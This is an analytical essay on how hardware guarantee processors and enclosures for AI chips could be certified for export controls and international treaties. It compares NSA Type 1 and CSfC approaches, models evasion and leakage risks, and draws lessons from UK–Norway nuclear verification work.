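Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security features to be too weak for a treaty. Chip makers usually design these features to stop commercial attackers, and cut corners on security testing because they rush to release new chips. Buyers often can't tell how secure a chip is, so they don't punish careless makers. Aarne and Petrie think an unhurried, open process with expert review would probably produce much more secure chips. Type 1 certification is unhurried and relies on experts, but it isn't open.

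The enclosure adds to the case for depth. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a circuit's logic matches its specification, but they can't do the same for the enclosure's wire mesh and sensors. Aarne and Petrie call the design of physical defences a much less established science than cryptography, and think the enclosure may need an entirely new design.

People therefore have to judge an enclosure by trying to break it, and NSA's knowledge of how states attack equipment would help most with this. For similar reasons, Aarne and Petrie propose rewarding intelligence agencies for finding ways to compromise the factory.

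Their plan for the supply chain goes further than anything publicly known about Type 1:

- Manufacturing machines would make only the approved design unless an international official authorised a change.
- Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and chance would decide which testing facility received it.
- Each major bloc would keep a representative in the factory, alongside cameras and background checks on staff.
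- Customers would receive a random selection of devices, so that somebody who had altered a batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

These controls are easier to apply to a single design made in few places, because each additional factory needs its own inspectors, cameras and locked machines, and each additional design needs its own detailed images for comparison.

The drawback is that everyone then depends on the same design. If somebody found a hardware flaw that no update could fix, it would affect every chip in the agreement, and governments would have to either stop all the chips or accept statements they no longer trust.

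### The case for public requirements and several makers

Under a CSfC-style scheme, anyone could read the requirements, and a suspicious government could hire its own laboratory to repeat the tests. China had no such option in its dispute with Nvidia over the H20. A published standard also doesn't depend on one agency's honesty or one company's willingness to share its technology.

Aarne and Petrie point out that chip makers often tie security functions to their own proprietary systems, so a government can't easily tell other manufacturers to copy them. A protection profile avoids this problem by stating what the function must do and letting each company decide how to build it. They also name open-source projects that could supply parts, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are designs for small security processors, and seL4, the core of an operating system. These projects have limited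 resources, but governments and philanthropists could give them more funding.

Having several makers would also reduce the effect of a flaw. If four companies each supply a quarter of the chips and one company's processor turns out to be breakable, a regulator can withhold licences from that quarter while the rest keep running.

But CSfC assumes that customers want their equipment to be secure. An agency has no reason to pick the weaker of two approved gateways, while a chip owner who plans to cheat would want the weakest approved processor. Suppose four makers' processors each have an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that the owner can use. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, and the owner needs to buy only that one.

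CSfC protects the same data with two products, so an attacker has to break both. If a regulator instead approved several products and let each owner choose one, an owner trying to evade the controls could choose the weakest, so the whole scheme would be about as strong as that product. The regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the product for owners, or by limiting how many chips of one make an owner may run together.

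### Two checkers on one chip

Putting two makers' products on the same chip would be closer to real CSfC layering. But the outer encryptor in a CSfC system sees only data that the inner one has already encrypted, so it can't leak the unencrypted data. A checker on an AI chip, by contrast, has to read the workload to judge it, so a second checker is another device that might leak the owner's secrets. It might also wrongly stop the chip.

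Suppose each checker has the same probability p of missing an evasion, of wrongly refusing a permitted workload, and of leaking. If both must approve and they fail independently, an owner evades the rule with probability p². Wrongful refusals and leaks each have probability 1 − (1 − p)², because one failing checker is enough to cause either. The table uses p = 0.05 and compares other voting rules.

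| Arrangement | Evasion | Wrongful refusal | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two checkers, both must approve | 0.0025 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Two checkers, either may approve | 0.0975 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| Three checkers, two must approve | 0.00725 | 0.00725 | 0.143 |

Requiring two checkers to both approve makes evasion 20 times less likely but nearly doubles the chances of leakage and wrongful refusal. Adding a third checker and deciding by majority vote fixes the wrongful refusals but makes leakage worse. Owners would probably resist extra checkers, because they bear most of the risk while the regulator gets most of the benefit.

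The evasion figures are also optimistic, because the failures are unlikely to be independent. Two checkers that enforce the same badly written rule will let the same trick through, such as exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as training data.

Leakage can be less likely than the table suggests. In Aarne and Petrie's version, the device locks if the two processors' outputs differ. If neither processor has its own connection to the outside, and a separate part releases a conclusion only when both produce it, then a processor that hid a secret in its output would cause a mismatch. Leaking by that route would take both processors, which brings its probability back to 0.0025.

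The separate part should also do the signing, because many digital signatures contain a random-looking number in which a compromised processor could hide data. Neither precaution stops a processor from leaking data through its timing or power use.

### One enclosure around both

The second checker doesn't help against an owner who can open the enclosure and replace both checkers. If the owner has a chance e of doing this unnoticed, the chance of evasion is e + (1 − e)p with one checker and e + (1 − e)p² with two.

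| Chance of opening the enclosure undetected | Evasion with one checker | Evasion with two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.1% |

The second checker is worth having against a company that can hardly ever get inside the enclosure, but it makes almost no difference against a state that succeeds half the time. Against such a state, money would be better spent on the enclosure or on inspections.

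Enclosures can be layered, much as encryption can. An attacker who opens the outer casing still has to open the inner one, which may come from a different country. Two casings around a whole AI chip would make it harder to cool, but the part that compares the two processors could sit in several casings because it does little work and gives off little heat.

Layering also suits the traffic between chips, where an outer encryptor would handle only ciphertext, as in CSfC. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the links between neighbouring chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, so a second layer would presumably bring the total to about 6%.

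Ansari describes a different kind of redundancy, which Petrie proposed as a separate design. About 10,000 tiny blocks spread across the chip would each check the licence and be able to switch off part of the chip's essential circuitry. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. An owner would have to disable many of them to use the chip without a licence. But the blocks are copies of one design, so they would all share any bug in it. Ansari considers a single guarantee processor easier to protect physically but also a single point of failure.

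### Price, time and revision

Certification costs little per chip at high volume. If development and certification cost $20 million, that comes to $20 per chip for a million chips but $20,000 per chip for a trial of 1,000, so governments would probably have to pay for the first devices.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% if there is high-level support. For a $30,000 chip, 1% is $300, so the certificate could cost 15 times as much and still fit within the lowest limit.

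Extra hardware costs much more than the certificate. As an example, Aarne and Petrie say redundant security parts might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. That increase would be $1,500 per chip, or $1.5 billion for a million chips, 75 times the cost of the certificate.

Delay is expensive too. A million chips at $30,000 each cost $30 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, holding them back for one month would cost $500 million, 25 times as much as certifying them.

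An evaluation that started only when the chip was finished would cause a long delay. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of chips stays useful for the most advanced AI work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out. If the successor comes out after one or two years, a chip is useful for 3.7 to 5.9 years in total. An 18-month evaluation, the low end of the Type 1 estimates, would take up about a quarter to two-fifths of that time.

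NSA avoids some of this by working with the engineers from the start, and a chip certifier could do the same. But the rules will change faster than the chips, and repeating a deep evaluation for every new rule would be impractical. Deep evaluation therefore makes sense only for the parts that can stay the same across generations.

The technology has also been delayed. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted that a concentrated effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no working prototypes. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a quick, "better-than-nothing" interim standard based on existing technology. A CSfC-style list of acceptable products would suit that stage, because the body could publish it long before anyone had finished a deep evaluation.

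### Why a secret certificate works between allies

Governments can rely on each other's secret evidence if they are allowed to see it. The United States and the United Kingdom have exchanged classified nuclear information under a 1958 agreement. According to a joint report published by the U.S. Department of Energy (2017), this let them test inspection methods on real warheads. If a method revealed classified information, the other side was already authorised to know it.

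Rivals can't do that, and their experts have little reason to trust each other's devices. *Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) quotes a Russian nuclear weapons expert at a demonstration in a US national laboratory in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

One device for verifying warheads was supposed to show a green light if it detected a genuine one. Princeton's Alexander Glaser explains in the university's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that if the inspected country owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light". A regulator who receives signed statements from a chip in a foreign data centre is in a similar position, except that the chip's owner may not have built it.

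### The UK–Norway information barrier

Since 2007 Norway and the United Kingdom have worked together on a device that both an inspector and the inspected country could trust. An inspector who wants to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a nuclear weapon can't examine it directly, because the measurements might reveal how to build such a weapon. The two governments therefore designed an information barrier, a system that takes the measurements, keeps them hidden and gives only a yes or no answer.

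*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the first version. A detector records gamma radiation, and software compares it with what the declared material should emit. The device shows a green light if the material is present and a red light if it is absent or there is too little of it, then deletes the measurements. Because the light reveals so little, the two governments considered a joint design essential for both sides to trust the result.

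They built two prototypes from the joint design, one in each country, using standard commercial electronics that are easy to inspect. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module for another and take the removed one away to examine. After the measurement, the inspector could check every module except the one that had processed the data.

Both prototypes worked in a June 2009 exercise in Norway. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a country dismantling one, using a mock-up that contained radioactive cobalt, and the United Kingdom played the inspectors. Norway supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and the inspectors didn't check that it was genuine, which is the hardest part of the problem.

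The follow-up report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes progress and some problems. In a second exercise in December 2010, the host wouldn't explain how the containers were built or provide plans of the building. The inspectors worried that the host could fake the measurement, and they never worked out a suitable way to inspect.

In autumn 2012 the team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present. The device checked whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. The team then made the calculation more accurate and tested the device again in 2014 on recognised standard samples.

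The team also wrote the software twice, once in Ada, a high-level programming language, and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions. They wanted to find out which version was easier to check, not to run both and compare the answers as in N-version programming.

The 2015 report describes the result as a research tool that several factors would make challenging to use in a real inspection. These difficulties remained even though the governments were already close partners and the device had one simple, fixed job. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote that almost thirty years of research by various teams had produced no viable and widely accepted system. Developers had found it difficult to show that a device had no hidden switches.

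Norway and the United Kingdom had also published their algorithm, so others could check it. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, reanalysed it with data from the project. They reported discrepancies in how it fitted the radiation peaks and said the developers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also tried to mislead the method with other radioactive sources. Reistad worked at a Norwegian institute that had helped to build the device, so the reanalysis was not really an outside audit, but a classified evaluation would have prevented even this much public criticism.

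### What carries over to chips

Like a Type 1 device, the information barrier is a single small, purpose-built design that specialists studied closely, but it uses commercial parts, as CSfC does. The two prototypes followed the same design, so they weren't two independent layers. Both sides designed and examined the barrier, which doesn't happen in either NSA model.

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in the other party from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating, and they want an inspection system that gives high confidence whatever the level of trust. Two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would notice a violation. Outsiders have to trust NSA to rely on Type 1 certification, so it can't give a rival government this confidence, however good the evaluation is.

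Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States worked out a procedure for the stage after the joint design. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, start from the problem that both sides want to be the last to examine the device in private. Their solution has six steps:

1. The two sides design the device together.
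2. The host checks several identical copies to make sure that they won't leak its secrets.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. The rest are sealed as spares.
4. The inspector takes the second copy apart and compares it with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together.
6. They use it for the inspection.

Tampering with one copy would help a host only if the inspector happened to choose that copy for the measurement rather than for dismantling. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive if taken too far, and that nobody understands its practical difficulties well.

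Inspecting devices by taking a sample of them apart would suit AI chips better than warhead detectors. Warhead detectors are expensive and exist in only a few copies, so an inspector can take apart only one or two. Under a treaty covering a million chips, inspectors could take apart a thousand.

The later stages are harder for chips because an arms inspector guards the chosen instrument until the measurement, whereas a chip stays with its owner for years. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed. A chip treaty has to deal with a side that doesn't, because a state may sign to slow down its rivals.

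Kütt and Glaser tried to make hidden switches less plausible by using a 6502, a 1970s processor found in early home computers. It has a few thousand transistors, so experts can understand all of it. A guarantee processor that rechecks a share of an AI chip's work can't be that simple, because one with 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power might need around a billion transistors. But the part that compares two conclusions, or the circuit that reacts to tampering, could be nearly as simple as a 6502.

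### A fixed core with replaceable rules

One hybrid would give the enclosure and the part that holds the signing key a deep, Type 1-style evaluation, and put the rule-checking software through public tests like those for CSfC components. Aarne and Petrie partly support this split, though they don't connect either half to NSA's programmes. They think experts can check existing software and circuit designs, while tamper protection may need close collaboration on a new design.

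The core would only keep the signing key, measure which version of the rule software is running, and sign the software's conclusion together with a fingerprint of that version. Suppose researchers find a bug in version 12 that lets owners hide part of a training run. The regulator would announce that it no longer accepts statements with version 12's fingerprint, and owners would install version 13 without changing the hardware. The core's certificate would stay valid because nothing in the core had changed.

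This arrangement applies the slow evaluation to the part where a mistake is hardest to repair. If the key store has a flaw, a software update cannot restore confidence in a key that someone might already have copied. A flaw in a rule is also serious, but the regulator can usually correct it within one licence period.

Different companies could write the rule software, but the regulator should choose which version to accept, for the same reason it shouldn't let owners pick the weakest processor. The core should also limit the software's output to a short conclusion in a fixed format, because the software can read the workload and could otherwise leak it.

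The two evaluations could leave a gap. The Ivanti certificate, for example, covered a network device but not its VPN. Here, the core's evaluators might assume that the software does a check that the software's evaluators assume the core does. One body would need to be responsible for testing the whole device.

### Hardware from one side, software from the other

Arms-control researchers have gone further and divided one device between two parties. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sandia National Laboratories design for measuring warheads. The host provides the hardware that processes the sensitive data, so the host is assured that it has no hidden transmitter. The inspector provides the software that runs on that hardware and therefore has more reason to believe the result. The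 result contains nothing secret, and each side brings its own unit to receive it.

On an AI chip, the owner's government could make the guarantee processor and the inspecting government could write the processor's software. This would suit a device that only verifies. If the device could also stop the chip, the inspecting government's software might restrict the chip in unexpected ways. For much the same reason, Aarne and Petrie reject letting one bloc build the guarantee processor for the other's chips.

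They are more hopeful about exchanging enclosures. Each bloc would design and make the enclosures for the other's chips, so each would have a strong motive to make enclosures that the other can't open. A government that built the processor in its own chips would know exactly what to attack, so it would make sense for the other side to make the enclosure around it.

The simplest division puts one checker from each party in the same enclosure. Its great advantage is that neither bloc has to trust the other's processor. Each processor also blocks backdoors in the other, so a third country could trust the pair if it believed that the two blocs wouldn't collude. The disadvantages are higher leakage and more wrongful refusals, both shown in the first table, and the cost of duplicate hardware.

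### Which option for which use

The three uses differ mainly in who has to believe the certificate and who is trying to cheat.

| Option | Export-control checks at home | State-run secure data centres | Agreements between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1-style certificate from one agency | More than most location checks need, and foreign buyers can't examine the evidence | Best fit, because the owner can trust the certifier | A rival has little reason to accept it |
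| CSfC-style list with public tests and several makers | Best fit, quick to start and easy to revise | Good for encrypting links and storage, with two layers | Useful as an interim standard |
| Deeply evaluated core with open, replaceable rule software | Good later, if rules go beyond location | Good if the rules change often | Best fit if both sides design and evaluate the core |
| One checker from each party | Adds cost for no clear benefit | Adds a second way to leak secrets | Worth its cost if the sides can't agree on one processor |

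A government enforcing its own export rules needs to know whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. The likely violators are smugglers and companies, and only the government has to accept the evidence. Ansari suggests adapting the performance counters already on chips for domestic regulation where cloud companies cooperate, and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance. Public tests would also help manufacturers sell abroad, because foreign customers could confirm that the location check does nothing else.

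In a state-run data centre, the owner wants the device to work, and the main threat is a foreign intelligence service. NSA designed Type 1 for this situation, where secret test methods are an advantage. The same certificate could serve close allies who are allowed to see the evidence. Layering is still worthwhile for data leaving the building, and ordinary CSfC designs already exist for that.

An agreement between rivals is the hardest case because either side may be the attacker. The two governments would need a jointly designed core, random samples to take apart, and inspections for as long as the chips were in use. If they distrusted each other too much to share a processor, they could use one from each side and accept the extra refusals, but they would still have to agree on who built the enclosure.
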